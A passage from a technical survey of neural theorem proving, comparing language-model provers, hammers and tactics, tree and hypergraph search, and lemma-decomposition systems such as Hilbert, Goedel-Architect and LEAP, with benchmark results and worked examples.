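| 160 million parameters, trained only on formal proofs | 29.0% |
| 774 million parameters, trained only on formal proofs | 31.6% |
| The same, after pre-training on web pages, code and mathematics | 42.6% |
| The same, after learning from its own proof searches | 47.2% |
| The same, with 32 attempts per theorem instead of 4 | 56.5% |

When the model learned only from formal proofs, making it almost five times larger added less than three percentage points. Pre-training on other text added eleven, which supports the idea that the model contributes something the formal library doesn't contain. It isn't clear that this was mathematical insight, because a version whose specialised pre-training used only code from GitHub reached 41.6%. Much of the gain may have come from handling formal notation better. Extra attempts added another nine points,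 a gain partly due to search.

### Sharing the work with a hammer

*Thor* offers a cleaner comparison, because it reports separately what the model and Sledgehammer proved. It ran Sledgehammer on the proof states in its training data and, wherever Sledgehammer succeeded, replaced the human's next step with a marker meaning "call the hammer". The model thus learned when to use Sledgehammer and left the choice of library facts to it. This suited the model, which was bad at choosing facts. When it worked alone, only 1.9% of its steps that needed library facts advanced the proof, compared with 28.2% of its other steps.

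| Test set | Sledgehammer alone | Model alone | Solved by at least one | Thor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PISA (Isabelle library theorems) | 25.7% | 39.0% | 48.8% | 57.0% |
| miniF2F | 10.4% | 24.2% | 27.5% | 29.9% |

At least 8.2% of the PISA theorems needed both the model and Sledgehammer in the same proof. One example is the theorem that deleting the largest element of a non-empty balanced tree reduces its size by one. The model started a proof by induction, supplied the induction rule and simplified the cases, and Sledgehammer then proved a case that needed facts about tree sizes. On the competition problems of miniF2F, combining the two solved only 2.4 percentage points more than running them separately. The library contains fewer useful facts for those problems, which may be why Sledgehammer helped less.

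The model suggests one step at a time in *Thor*, but writes the whole outline in *Draft, Sketch, and Prove*. A person or a language model first drafts a proof in ordinary language. Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, turns the draft into an Isabelle proof sketch. Sledgehammer and eleven common tactics then try to fill each gap in the sketch.

One problem is to show that 10a ≤ 28a² + 1 for every real number a. The draft introduces the square (a − 5/28)², which can't be negative. Multiplying it by 28 gives 28a² − 10a + 25/28 ≥ 0, and the claim follows because 25/28 is less than 1. The sketch states these facts as separate small claims, so the automated prover only has to do routine algebra.

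With up to 100 sketches per problem, the method proved 39.3% of the miniF2F test problems from human drafts and 38.9% from drafts by Minerva, a Google language model trained on mathematics. The same automated tools proved 20.9% without sketches. The rate with human drafts fell from 39.3% to 34.0% when Codex had to write the sketch without a draft, and to 30.3% when it had to write complete proofs instead of leaving gaps for the automated prover. Codex therefore proved more problems without the automated prover than the automated tools proved without Codex, though both rates were well below that of the full method.

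### Termination proofs in ACL2

Those systems used models from 2022 or earlier. Medley and Manolios's termination study found the same pattern with newer models, though the two parts divide the work differently. Their first test used 42 functions from a university course and past termination competitions. The built-in analysis proved that 65% of the course functions and 63% of the competition functions terminate. gpt-oss-120b reached 70% and 93%.

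The solutions to these problems might have been in the model's training data, so Medley and Manolios made new problems by combining old ones. In a "stacked" problem, an extra input decides which of two original functions runs. Adding the measures for the two functions gives a measure for the combination.

Each method had thirty minutes per stacked problem. The language model solved far more problems than the built-in analysis, but the analysis solved nine that the model didn't. In the best system, which used both, the analysis split the function into its loops and passed any loop it couldn't handle to the model. The model proposed a measure for that loop, and the analysis used it as a hint in the full proof. This system solved 39% more problems than the best language model alone and more than three times as many as the analysis alone.

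The model needed this help because it was poor at splitting problems up. Medley and Manolios took ten hard stacked problems and estimated how often gpt-oss-120b could solve each half separately. If the model handled the halves independently, its success rate on the whole problem should have been about the product of the two rates. On seven of the ten, it did no better than this, and usually worse. Telling the model how the problems had been built and how to combine the measures made little difference.

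Here the symbolic program did the planning and the model supplied the missing term, the reverse of the arrangement in *Draft, Sketch, and Prove*. The benchmark suits this arrangement unusually well because a stacked problem splits into the loops that the analysis searches for. The gain may be smaller than 39% on ordinary programs.

Medley and Manolios also varied what the model saw after a failed attempt. Both models did best when shown the error from the latest attempt and no history of earlier ones. But gpt-oss-120b also did fairly well with no feedback, a setting that ranked among the top four. Some of its success therefore came from guessing repeatedly and letting ACL2s check the guesses.

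### Proofs about the seL4 kernel

*Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* tests a combined system on seL4, an operating-system kernel whose correctness proofs are written in Isabelle. At each proof state it explores, the system requests 128 candidate steps from a small language model. With a trained version of Mistral-7B, the system proved 77.6% of about 2,800 theorems. Sledgehammer alone proved 40.3%, and a collection of simple tactics proved 5.9%. FVEL, an earlier system whose model writes whole proofs, proved 7.8%.

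Training on seL4 itself was essential. Without it, Mistral-7B proved nothing, even with the tree search. After training on proof steps from other seL4 theorems, it proved 59.8% with the search and no hammer. A larger general-purpose model, DeepSeek v3.2, had less success on a sample of 200 theorems:

| System | Theorems proved |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek alone | 5.5% |
| With tree search | 12.5% |
| With tree search, similar proof steps and relevant facts in the prompt | 33.0% |
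| The same, with Sledgehammer | 52.0% |
| Trained small model with tree search and Sledgehammer | 70.0% |

Much of what the small model supplied was probably familiarity with seL4's own lemmas and tactics rather than new mathematics. But it also helped on theorems from parts of seL4 that were absent from the training data. The system proved 69.8% of these, compared with 40.9% for Sledgehammer.

Some of the proofs contain new claims that the model proposed. One theorem is that if a property holds before the kernel handles a certain kind of memory fault, it still holds afterwards. The human proof is a single command that relies on lemmas written for it. The system found a 29-step proof without those lemmas. At four points, the model introduced a cut by proposing a new claim about the program's state partway through execution. Sledgehammer was not used.

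The model also made many useless suggestions. For one theorem about overflow in machine arithmetic, 44.2% of the 8,445 steps it proposed led to duplicate proof states, and symbolic tools found counterexamples to 52.3% of the remaining states. Discarding such states saved effort but did not directly raise the overall success rate.

In one group of 241 theorems that the system failed to prove, about 61% of the errors came from citing facts, methods or constants that did not exist. Sledgehammer could not close any of the goals left over in these 241 cases. The two methods have different strengths, but many theorems are still beyond both.

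### How much the built-in tactics do

An obvious objection is that a proof written by a model may owe most of its success to the tactics it calls. Lean's `simp` rewrites a goal with known facts, and `linarith` proves inequalities that follow by adding and scaling the hypotheses. `nlinarith` extends this to some inequalities with products. `grind` is more general and borrows techniques from SMT solvers, which are automatic provers with built-in procedures for arithmetic and similar theories. These tactics are symbolic programs, and a single call to one may run a substantial search even when the model's proof is only one line long.

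The simplest test is to run the tactics without a model. In *MINIF2F-DAFNY*, Bakšys, Zetzsche and colleagues (2025) found that `grind` alone proves 79 of the 244 miniF2F test problems, or 32.4%. They also translated the problems into Dafny, a programming language with a verifier that passes proof obligations to an SMT solver. Dafny accepted 95 problems, or 38.9%, with an empty proof. Together, `grind` and Dafny proved 107 problems, or 44%.

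Claude Opus 4.6, the best language model in the study, raised Dafny's total to 153 problems, or 62.7%, with four attempts at each. More than three-fifths of those 153 needed no model, since Dafny could verify them with an empty proof. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 43.9%, only twelve problems more than the empty proof.

Competition problems may be unusually easy for tactics. *SorryDB* (Letson, Sarra and colleagues, 2026) instead used 1,000 unfinished goals from active Lean projects. A fixed list of tactics closed 8.4% of them. In one attempt, GPT-5.2 closed 6.2%, Claude Opus 4.5 closed 7.8% and Gemini 3 Pro closed 11.0%. With 32 attempts, Gemini closed 20.5%. These models are about a year old, and newer ones would presumably do better. Each of the language models and other provers missed at least one goal that the tactics closed. The tactics' rate may also be on the low side, since people who work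 in Lean often try tactics before leaving a goal unfinished.

Tactics can also be responsible for a proof that seems to follow a model's plan. *Draft, Sketch, and Prove* examined 50 Minerva drafts that had led to successful proofs. In 13 cases the draft was wrong or meaningless, and the automated prover had found the proof mostly without it. One of the paper's featured examples is a 1959 olympiad problem, to prove that (21n + 4)/(14n + 3) is always in lowest terms. The method solved it with a Minerva draft but not with the human-written one. Bakšys and colleagues report that Dafny proves it with an empty proof.

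These results mean that a prover's score needs a tactics-only baseline for comparison. They don't show that tactics account for most of a prover's success on harder problems. The best Lean systems solve nearly all of miniF2F, whereas `grind` alone solves a third. Other tactics would solve more, but they often need preparation before they work. *FormalMATH* (2025) finds that language models rely too heavily on `linarith` and `nlinarith`, and that direct calls to `nlinarith` fail when the model has skipped the intermediate steps. It also finds that automated tactics are often poor at supplying explicit witnesses.

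A 1964 olympiad problem in the study by Bakšys and colleagues shows what such preparation can involve. If a, b and c are the sides of a triangle, the problem is to prove that

a²(b + c − a) + b²(c + a − b) + c²(a + b − c) ≤ 3abc

Claude Sonnet 4 introduced three new expressions, (a − b)²(a + b − c), (b − c)²(b + c − a) and (c − a)²(c + a − b). None of them can be negative, because any two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. Their sum is twice the right side of the inequality minus twice the left, so the right side must be at least as large. The solver could check each of these facts once the model had supplied the expressions. Since the problem is more than sixty years old, the model may have reproduced the trick from its training data. That would make this a poor example of invention, but the expressions would still have come from the model.

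## Search over proof states as a tree or graph

Sometimes one suggested tactic finishes a proof. *BFS-Prover* (Xin, Xi and colleagues, 2025) gives a one-step proof of the same 1964 inequality, in which the model passes the squares of a − b, b − c and c − a to `nlinarith` as hints. Most proofs need more steps. When a model suggests several tactics at every step, the prover soon has far more unfinished proofs than it can continue, so it needs a rule for choosing among them.

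GPT-f and many provers after it use step-level search. The model reads one proof state and suggests the next tactic, and the proof assistant runs it straight away. The prover records the results as a tree of proof states, linked by the tactics that ran without error.

### Best-first search

*Proving Theorems Recursively* (2024) describes the procedure that GPT-f introduced:

1. Take the unexplored state with the highest score.
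2. Give it to the model and sample several tactics.
3. Run each tactic in the proof assistant. Drop those that fail, and add the states that the others produce to the queue.
4. Stop if a tactic has finished the proof or the budget has run out. Otherwise go back to step 1.

A state's score is the sum of the log probabilities that the model assigned to the tactics leading to it. This sum is the logarithm of the product of those probabilities, so paths that the model was more likely to generate score higher. Logarithms of numbers below 1 are negative, so the best score is closest to zero.

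Here is an example with five states. From the starting state R, one tactic (probability 0.6) leads to A and another (probability 0.3) leads to B, which is a dead end. From A, the only tactic that works has probability 0.6 and leads to C. From C, a tactic with probability 0.6 leads to D, where the next tactic finishes the proof.

| State | Steps from R | Probability of the path | Sum of logs | Sum ÷ √steps | Sum ÷ steps |
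|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.6 | −0.51 | −0.51 | −0.51 |
| B | 1 | 0.3 | −1.20 | −1.20 | −1.20 |
| C | 2 | 0.36 | −1.02 | −0.72 | −0.51 |
| D | 3 | 0.216 | −1.53 | −0.88 | −0.51 |

With the plain sum, the prover explores R, A and C, then B, because B's score of −1.20 is higher than D's −1.53. If a tactic with probability 0.9 led from B to another state, that state would score −1.31 and also come before D. The detour is short here, but the bias grows with path length. A path of ten tactics, each with probability 0.6, has a total probability of about 0.6%, so it ranks below a single-tactic path with probability 1%.

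The usual correction divides the sum by a power of the path's length, L^α, where α is between 0 and 1. The last two columns show α = 0.5 and α = 1, and with either value the prover goes straight from C to D. Too strong a correction could lead the search a long way down a useless path if the model gives high probabilities to pointless steps. With α = 1, for example, the score is an average, so the likely step after B would score −0.65, better than B itself. Xin, Xi and colleagues used α = 0.5 in their main test.

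### Monte Carlo tree search

This score depends only on the probabilities the model gave to the tactics. Even if the prover has explored thirty states below A without progress, the next one keeps its place in the queue. Monte Carlo tree search takes such results into account. Färber and Kaliszyk believed their *Monte Carlo Connection Prover* (2016) was the first work to apply it to theorem proving. Neither that work nor the later rlCoP used a language model.

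In each round, the program starts at the root and follows the most promising tactics down to an unexplored state. It gets tactics for that state from the model and estimates how promising the state is. It then updates the average for each tactic on the path back to the root. Early game-playing programs made the estimate by playing random moves to the end of the game. Provers usually use a trained network, called a critic or value function.

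Many of them use a variant of rlCoP's formula and choose the tactic t with the highest value of

Q(t) + c · P(t) · √N / (1 + n(t))

where n(t) and N again count visits to the tactic and to the state, Q(t) is the average value found beyond t, P(t) is the model's probability for t, and c is a constant. Suppose c = 1, and one tactic has P = 0.6, eight visits and an average of 0.2, while another has P = 0.3, one visit and an average of 0.1. The first scores 0.2 + 0.6 · 3/9 = 0.40, and the second scores 0.1 + 0.3 · 3/2 = 0.55. The search picks the second. If its average stays at 0.1, the search tries it once more and then goes back to the first.

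*HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving* (Lample, Lachaux and colleagues, 2022) lists several ways proving differs from chess or Go. The choice of tactics is unlimited, so the search can only consider those the model suggests. One bad tactic can leave an unprovable goal, on which the search may spend much of its budget, whereas a weak move in chess need not lose the game. Xin, Xi and colleagues add that a proof attempt has no losing position and can go on indefinitely, which makes partial progress hard to judge.

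One remedy for the first difficulty, used in *REAP* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026), is to sample new tactics from the model at a state as the search visits it more often.

### Why several goals need a hypergraph

Many tactics leave more than one goal. Lample and colleagues give the example of proving n + k ≤ m + k from n ≤ m by induction on k. The tactic `induction k` leaves a base case and an induction step, and the proof needs both.

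If the prover keeps both goals in a single state, it has to search over combinations. Five ways to continue the first goal and five ways to continue the second give 25 combined states, compared with ten states if each goal has its own node. Separate nodes also let the prover keep a proof of one goal while it tries different approaches to the other.

A hyperedge joins a node to a set of nodes, rather than to just one as an ordinary edge does, so a single tactic can lead from a goal to all its subgoals. A graph with such edges is a hypergraph, and it contains the same information as the AND/OR graph described earlier. A finished proof is a hypertree, an acyclic part of this graph in which every branch ends in a tactic that leaves no goals.

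The prover can't always separate the goals. To prove that some number lies between 3 and 5, it may leave the number open as ?x and get the goals 3 < ?x and ?x < 5. Setting ?x = 10 solves the first goal but makes the second impossible. Lean calls such a placeholder a metavariable, and Lample and colleagues keep goals that share a metavariable together.

### HyperTree Proof Search

Lample and colleagues' method, HyperTree Proof Search, adapts Monte Carlo tree search to hypergraphs. It repeats three phases.

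In the **selection** phase, the program starts from the theorem and picks a tactic with the formula above (or a close variant). It then does the same for every subgoal that tactic produces, and continues until every branch ends in a goal that it has either solved or not yet explored. The result is a partial proof that would be complete if the program proved the unexplored goals.

In the **expansion** phase, the model suggests tactics for each unexplored goal, and the proof assistant runs them. If several tactics leave the same subgoals, the program keeps only one of them (the fastest, in Lean). A goal counts as solved by the same rule as in an AND/OR graph. It counts as invalid once every suggested tactic has failed or led to an invalid subgoal. The program deletes tactics that lead to invalid goals, so later rounds skip them.

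In the **back-up** phase, a solved goal gets the value 1, an invalid goal gets 0, and the critic estimates the value of any other goal at the end of a branch. Going back up, the value of a goal is the product of the values of its subgoals:

v(g) = v(g₁) · v(g₂) · …

Suppose the chosen tactic splits g into g₁ and g₂. The tactic for g₁ leaves g₃ and g₄, and the tactic for g₂ leaves g₅. The expansion phase has just solved g₃, so its value is 1, and the critic gives 0.1 for g₄ and 0.5 for g₅. Then v(g₁) = 1 · 0.1 = 0.1, v(g₂) = 0.5, and v(g) = 0.1 · 0.5 = 0.05. For each tactic in the partial proof, the program adds one to its visit count and adds the new value of its goal to a running total. The next selection uses the average Q, which is the total divided by the count.

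Lample and colleagues multiply the values of the subgoals, treating each value as a probability of success and assuming for simplicity that the subgoals are independent. Two cases of one induction are often easy or hard together, and the product then underestimates the chance of proving both. Wang and colleagues instead estimate how many steps each subgoal still needs, and use the estimate for the hardest unsolved one.

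A search can also follow one subgoal at a time, as in a game where one player picks tactics and the other picks the hardest goal. Lample and colleagues rejected this because the search could overlook a subgoal that looks easy but has no proof. Exploring all subgoals together is practical because most tactics leave only one or two.

With 32 attempts per theorem, a model trained only on existing proofs and using this search proved 65.4% of the Metamath validation theorems, while GPT-f proved 56.5%. On the miniF2F test set, with 64 attempts per theorem, Lample and colleagues' system proved 41.0% after training on its own searches, while GPT-f proved 36.6%. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the search, since the models and their training also differed.

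The ablations are more informative about the critic. When Lample and colleagues removed it, the share of Metamath test theorems proved within eight attempts fell from 57.4% to 52.2%. On a set of 160 mathematical identities, the share solved at any time during training fell from 78.1% to 65.6%. None of the main ablations ran the same model with best-first search.

### Merging identical states

A search tree stores a proof state once for each path that leads to it. Five steps that can come in any order produce 120 branches but only 32 different states, one for each subset of steps completed. Duplicates are also common in practice, as in the search for a proof of an seL4 theorem about overflow.

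Merging duplicate states turns the tree into a graph, so one proof of a state works for every path that reaches it, as with the repeated goal p in the first example. Merging also combines the visit counts and averages from different paths, which guides the search better. Hypertree search gets part of this benefit because it allows a new tactic to lead to a goal already in the graph.

Aristotle, a prover from the company Harmonic, uses merging more systematically. *Aristotle* (Harmonic Team, 2025) treats two Lean states as equal if their goals, hypotheses and variable names match, and two actions as equal if they have the same effect. An action can be one tactic or several, with comments in ordinary language, so the model can write the same step in many ways. The search chooses the most promising action and then works first on the hardest goal that the action leaves. It can also use part of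 its search budget to try to disprove a goal. If it succeeds, it can drop every plan that depends on that goal.

Merging states that look identical can cause problems, because a few Lean tactics depend on information outside the visible state and can behave differently in each. The Harmonic Team worked around this. Updating a graph can also take longer than updating a tree, because in the worst case each update touches every node, but the team saw no slowdown from this in practice. As in LEAP, a finished proof must be free of loops.

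Aristotle produced Lean proofs for five of the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. Merging may have helped, but the result doesn't show how much, because the system also used a model with more than 200 billion parameters, many parallel runs, a separate geometry solver, a second layer that proposed lemmas, and retraining on its own attempts at the contest problems.

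### Evidence that a simple search is nearly as good

*DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5* (Xin, Ren and colleagues, 2024) gives the clearest early comparison of the same model with and without a tree search. The model had seven billion parameters and is now well out of date. Without the search, it wrote each complete proof from scratch. With the search, it still wrote complete proofs, but Lean cut each one off at the first error and added the valid steps to a tree. The search then picked a state from anywhere in the tree, and the model continued from there with the current goals in its prompt.

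Almost every attempt fails, so finished proofs alone give a tree search very little to learn from. Xin, Ren and colleagues therefore rewarded it for reaching states it had not seen before, and gave recent results more weight. On miniF2F, the scores were:

| Proofs generated per problem | Independent attempts | Tree search |
|---|---|---|
| 3,200 | 54.9% | 55.0% |
| 25,600 | 58.4% | 59.6% |
| 102,400 | 60.2% | 62.7% |

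At the largest budget, the search solved six more of the 244 problems. Removing any one of the reward for new states, the extra weight on recent results, or the goals in the prompt lowered the score to about 61%. On the 186 test problems of ProofNet, a set of undergraduate exercises, independent attempts did slightly better than the tree search at 3,200 proofs per problem (22.0% against 21.5%), but the tree search solved three more problems at 25,600.

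BFS-Prover takes the argument further. Xin, Xi and colleagues think researchers dismissed best-first search too soon, and that it can match more complicated methods if the model is good enough. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model over ten rounds of search and retraining, starting with about 900,000 unproved statements. In each round they set aside the easiest problems, so the model learned mainly from harder ones. Their comparison on miniF2F included two other best-first provers, InternLM2.5-StepProver and HunyuanProver, both of which used critics:

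| Prover | Search | Model calls per problem | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 | Monte Carlo tree search | 204,800 | 63.5% |
| InternLM2.5-StepProver | Best-first with critic | 4,915,200 | 65.9% |
| HunyuanProver | Best-first with critic | 1,920,000 | 68.4% |
| BFS-Prover | Best-first | 2,457,600 | 70.8% |

The budgets differ greatly. A call to DeepSeek's model can also produce the whole rest of a proof, while a call to one of the others produces a single tactic. Using a critic roughly doubles the number of calls. BFS-Prover still scored 65.0% with only 76,800 calls per problem, which shows that a prover could take the lead at the time without an elaborate search. Monte Carlo tree search might still have improved the same model, but Xin, Xi and colleagues don't report testing this.

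Their training results suggest that the bias against long proofs matters less as the model improves. They used no length correction during training, but the average proof in their samples still grew from 10.2 tactics in an earlier round to 16.7 in a later one. A better model gives the right steps higher probabilities, so long paths are penalized less in the ranking. Some variety in the search seems to help. Combining runs with α = 0, 0.5 and 1 raised the score to 72.95%, though with a larger total budget.

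*Monte Carlo Tree Search Applications to Neural Theorem Proving* (LaBelle, 2024), an MIT thesis, compared best-first search, random walks and Monte Carlo tree search using the same small model, ReProver, and the same computing budget. All the trials together proved about 55.0% of the test theorems, while the original reported result for ReProver was 51.2% with one attempt per theorem. For most of the remaining theorems, the model probably wasn't suggesting the tactics that a proof needed, and no method of choosing among its suggestions could make up for that.

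The pattern still holds for a small prover that Wang and colleagues published in November 2026. It has 1.7 billion parameters and uses Monte Carlo tree search. With 32 attempts per problem and up to 512 rounds of search per attempt, it solved 188 of the 244 miniF2F problems. Raising the limit to 8,192 rounds added only seven problems. At that higher limit, the prover solved two fewer without its critic.

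### The case for keeping the search

Those who still use tree search can cite the same DeepSeek table, where its advantage over independent attempts grew from almost nothing to 2.5 percentage points as the number of proofs allowed per problem increased. Tree search scored 59.6% with 25,600 proofs per problem, close to the 60.2% that independent attempts reached with four times as many. A difference of a few problems at a fixed number of proofs can therefore correspond to a substantial saving in computation.

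Xin, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Multi-Turn Off-Policy RL and Multi-Agent Tree Search*, defend step-level proving for another reason. A model that writes a whole proof at once has to predict Lean's goals after each tactic, but a step-level model is given them. Their example is the competition problem of proving that f(84) = 997, where f is a function on the whole numbers with f(n) = n − 3 for n ≥ 1000 and f(n) = f(f(n + 5)) otherwise. Their prover, BFS-Prover-V2, did it with a single call to `simp`, while DeepSeek-Prover-V2, which writes whole proofs, needed more than 2,000 lines.

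The example shows that access to the goals can help a model learn which powerful tactics will work. It is weaker evidence that search is needed, because the proof has only one step and a whole-proof model could also write it.

Search also produces training data, including proofs of subgoals from attempts that failed overall, so it can be worthwhile even if it adds little to the final score.

### After models learned to write whole proofs

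By 2025, the leading whole-proof models had overtaken step-level search on miniF2F. Xin, Zheng and colleagues list these results, where "combined runs" means that the score adds up problems solved in many runs, without a fixed number of attempts:

| Prover | Method | Attempts per problem | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFS-Prover-V2 | Step-level search | Combined runs | 86.1% |
| BFS-Prover-V2 with planner | Step-level search on planned subgoals | Combined runs | 95.1% |
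| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | Whole proofs | 8,192 | 88.9% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | Whole proofs | 8,192 | 92.2% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 with self-correction | Whole proofs, then repairs | 1,024 | 92.6% |
| Seed-Prover | Whole proofs, then repairs | Combined runs | 99.6% |

Correcting proofs with Lean's error messages removes much of the advantage that step-level search had. The model also gets feedback on what its tactics did, but only after it has written a proof. With this feedback, Goedel-Prover-V2 needed an eighth as many attempts to reach about the same score, though each attempt involved more work.

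The planner in the second row is Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model from Google. It splits the theorem into a list of subgoals, and several copies of the step-level prover search in parallel for a proof of the first. Once one copy succeeds, the subgoal becomes an extra hypothesis and all the copies move on to the next. If they get stuck, the planner is given what they have proved and revises the list. The planner raised the score by nine percentage points, or 22 problems. The runs with and without it were not held to the same amount of computation, so some of the gain may come from extra computation.

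Aristotle has a similar structure. A language model breaks an ordinary-language proof into lemmas, and a step-level search tries to prove each one. Seed-Prover, which writes and repairs whole proofs, also produced gold-medal work at the 2025 olympiad. The Harmonic Team note that the two approaches had alternated in the lead on other tests over the previous two years.

Researchers still use step-level search, particularly with small models. Hsiang and colleagues' current software library offers depth-first search, Monte Carlo tree search and whole-proof generation. With 32 attempts per problem, Wang and colleagues' step-level prover scored 79.9% on miniF2F, and Kimina-Prover-RL, a whole-proof model of the same size, scored 76.6%. But each of the step-level prover's attempts could include up to 8,192 rounds of search, while Kimina-Prover-RL produced one proof per attempt.

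Steps have also grown longer. Wang and colleagues compared three stages of their model on 151 problems that all three had solved. From the first stage to the last, the average proof shrank from 21.7 steps to 5.2, while the typical step grew from 19 characters to 66 and took Lean more than three times as long to run. The model had learned to combine several tactics in one step, including intermediate claims and their proofs. If one step can contain the proof of a small lemma, it makes sense to search over lemmas directly, as LEAP and *LEVER* (2026) do.

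## Search over lemmas as a graph

When a prover searches over lemmas, at each step the model gives it a few intermediate statements and an argument that the goal follows from them. Each statement then becomes a new goal. Provers work this way mainly because language models can often follow a long proof but seldom write all of it correctly in Lean in one attempt. On Lean-IMO-Bench, a collection of olympiad-style problems by Kung and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only six of the 30 basic problems and one of the 30 advanced ones. The totals were the same when Kung and colleagues also gave it a correct proof in ordinary language, so having the argument was not enough.

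A prover could need far fewer attempts if it saves each lemma it proves. Suppose a proof consists of ten lemmas and the model gets each one right half the time, independently of the others. It will write the whole proof correctly about once in a thousand attempts. If the prover keeps every lemma that passes the checker, it needs about twenty short attempts in total. But this calculation assumes that the ten lemmas are already chosen, and that they are true and useful. A prover has to guess them, and graph scaffolds differ mainly in what they do when a guessed lemma is false or unhelpful.

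### Blueprints made by people

Mathematicians were already dividing large Lean projects this way, using blueprints. A blueprint is a graph of the definitions and lemmas a formal proof will need, with each one explained in ordinary language and linked to the results it depends on. Patrick Massot's tool leanblueprint draws the graph from a LaTeX document. The teams formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem and the prime number theorem use blueprints to divide the work, because a contributor can prove one lemma without working through the rest.

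With leanblueprint, people had to keep the document and the Lean code consistent by hand. *LeanArchitect* (Zhu, Monticone and colleagues, 2026) moved the blueprint into the code. Its package identifies which results each proof uses and which proofs still contain `sorry`. An author who leaves a lemma unproved can write `sorry_using` and list the results its proof should need. Both Goedel-Architect and LEVER rely on this command.

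A dependency graph can also expose mistakes that the kernel can't detect. In the prime number theorem project, Terence Tao noticed that an AI-generated proof of one lemma used none of the lemmas around it. The lemma's statement turned out to be valid Lean with the wrong meaning.

Zhu and colleagues also tried a blueprint with AI systems doing most of the work. GPT-5 Pro wrote one for a version of Taylor's theorem in several variables, and Aristotle tried to prove the lemmas. After some revision, three lemmas were still unproved. GPT-5 Pro had used the wrong Lean notion of derivative for a function on an interval, which made some of the statements false. People had to correct them and finish the proofs. Asking GPT-5 Pro to refine the blueprint did not reliably fix such problems, partly because Aristotle returned little more than a list of the lemmas it failed to prove.

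### Recursive decomposition in Hilbert

*Draft, Sketch, and Prove* had split each problem only once, so a gap that was too hard for the automated prover ended the attempt. Varambally, Voice and colleagues (2025), in *Hilbert*, split the gaps again. Their system pairs a general-purpose model, usually Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a smaller model trained to write Lean proofs. It works as follows:

1. The small model tries to prove the theorem four times.
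2. If it fails, Gemini searches Mathlib, writes a proof in ordinary language and turns it into a proof sketch.
3. Gemini restates each gap as a separate theorem. Lean checks that the original theorem would follow from them.
4. The small model tries each of these subgoals four times. If it fails, Gemini judges whether the subgoal is true. A false subgoal sends the system back to write a new sketch. For a true one, Gemini tries to write a short proof itself.
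5. Any subgoal still unproved goes through the same procedure from step 2, down to at most five levels.

On miniF2F, the small model alone proved 75% of the problems with four attempts at each. Hilbert reached 98.4% with two levels of decomposition and 99.2% in its full version. Much of that rise may come from Gemini and the extra computation. On the hardest problems, Hilbert used more than 20 million tokens, far more than fits in a model's context window.

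Hilbert's results on PutnamBench depended heavily on the model that wrote the plans. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, it proved 462 of 660 problems (70%). With the weaker gpt-oss-120b, it proved 88 (13.3%). The small prover model had reached 13.4% on a slightly different version of the set without decomposition, by correcting its own proofs over 184 attempts. The recursive procedure therefore seems to have added almost nothing on this benchmark until a strong model chose the subgoals.

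Hilbert's decompositions form a tree. If a subgoal remains unproved at the lowest level, the system starts again with a new sketch, and it may prove very similar subgoals in several branches.

### One blueprint for the whole proof

In *Goedel-Architect* (Chung, Cai and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes a blueprint for the entire proof and revises all of it after each round of attempts, rather than working recursively. The first blueprint is a single Lean file of definitions and unproved lemmas, each with a list of the results its proof may use. The system then tries to prove all the lemmas in parallel. The prompt for each attempt stays short because it includes only the lemma and the results on its list.

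An attempt can end with a proof, a disproof or a forfeit. For a disproof, Lean checks a proof of the lemma's negation. For a forfeit, the model has to explain where it got stuck, whether the lemma seems false or just too hard, and how the problem might be fixed. The reviser uses these reports to change the graph but keeps the lemmas that already have proofs. GPT-5 Pro lacked this kind of feedback in the Taylor's theorem experiment.

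The prover disproved at least one lemma on 292 of the 672 PutnamBench problems. In one problem, the blueprint included a lemma that any non-decreasing whole-number function with f(mn) = f(m)f(n) must be a power function, n^k. The prover found a counterexample, the function that is always zero. The next blueprint added the condition f(1) = 1, which rules out the zero function.

A forfeit helped with a 1985 problem. The key lemma was that if a polynomial of degree five has leading coefficient 1 and five different whole-number roots, it has at least three nonzero coefficients. The prover ran out of budget but left an outline in its report. With fewer than three nonzero coefficients, the polynomial must be x⁵ or x⁵ + axᵏ, and the outline gave a different reason why each case fails:

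- x⁵ has only the root 0.
- If k is 2 or more, x² divides the polynomial, so 0 is a repeated root.
- If k = 0, the polynomial x⁵ + a has at most one whole-number root.
- If k = 1, it factors as x(x⁴ + a), which has at most three.

The reviser made each case a lemma, and the prover then proved them all.

With the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the first blueprints led to proofs of 200 PutnamBench problems. After 16 rounds of revision, the total was 508, at a cost of $294 for the whole set.

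Chung and colleagues also ran Hilbert's procedure with DeepSeek-V4-Flash in both roles. It proved 83.6% of miniF2F, while Goedel-Architect proved 99.2%. Hilbert's designers intended it to use a specialised prover, and the lack of one may have put this version at a disadvantage. But the same DeepSeek model proved 97.1% without decomposition when it had Lean tools and 32 attempts per problem. Apparently, decomposing an easy problem badly can be worse than not decomposing it.

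The initial plan can also be the obstacle. Chung and colleagues studied nine problems that Goedel-Architect had failed to solve in 4 to 12 runs each. Goedel-Architect solved all nine when they gave it an ordinary-language proof by Gemini 3.1 Pro for its first blueprint to follow. They conclude that the hard part was producing a blueprint from the formal statement alone. But Gemini is also a stronger model than the one doing the rest of the work, so some of the improvement must come from Gemini's mathematical ability.

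A blueprint is a graph, but it contains only one plan at a time. In AND/OR graph terms, each lemma has a single decomposition, and a revision replaces it.

### How LEAP works

LEAP, which Kung and colleagues released in June 2026, keeps the alternatives. It uses a general-purpose model for every task, Gemini 3.1 Pro in the main experiments, and it handles each goal in these steps:

1. **Read the graph.** LEAP collects the goal's statement, its dependencies and any related lemmas it has stored.
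2. **Try a direct proof.** The model writes a proof in ordinary language, translates it into Lean and revises the code in response to errors. It can also search Mathlib.
3. **Draft a blueprint.** If the direct attempt fails, the model explains in ordinary language how the goal would follow from some new lemmas.
4. **Compile a sketch.** The model turns this blueprint into a proof sketch, which Lean has to accept.
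5. **Check the decomposition.** A separate call to a language model judges whether the lemmas are relevant, easier than the goal and likely to lead to a proof. If the decomposition passes and wouldn't make the graph circular, the software adds it.
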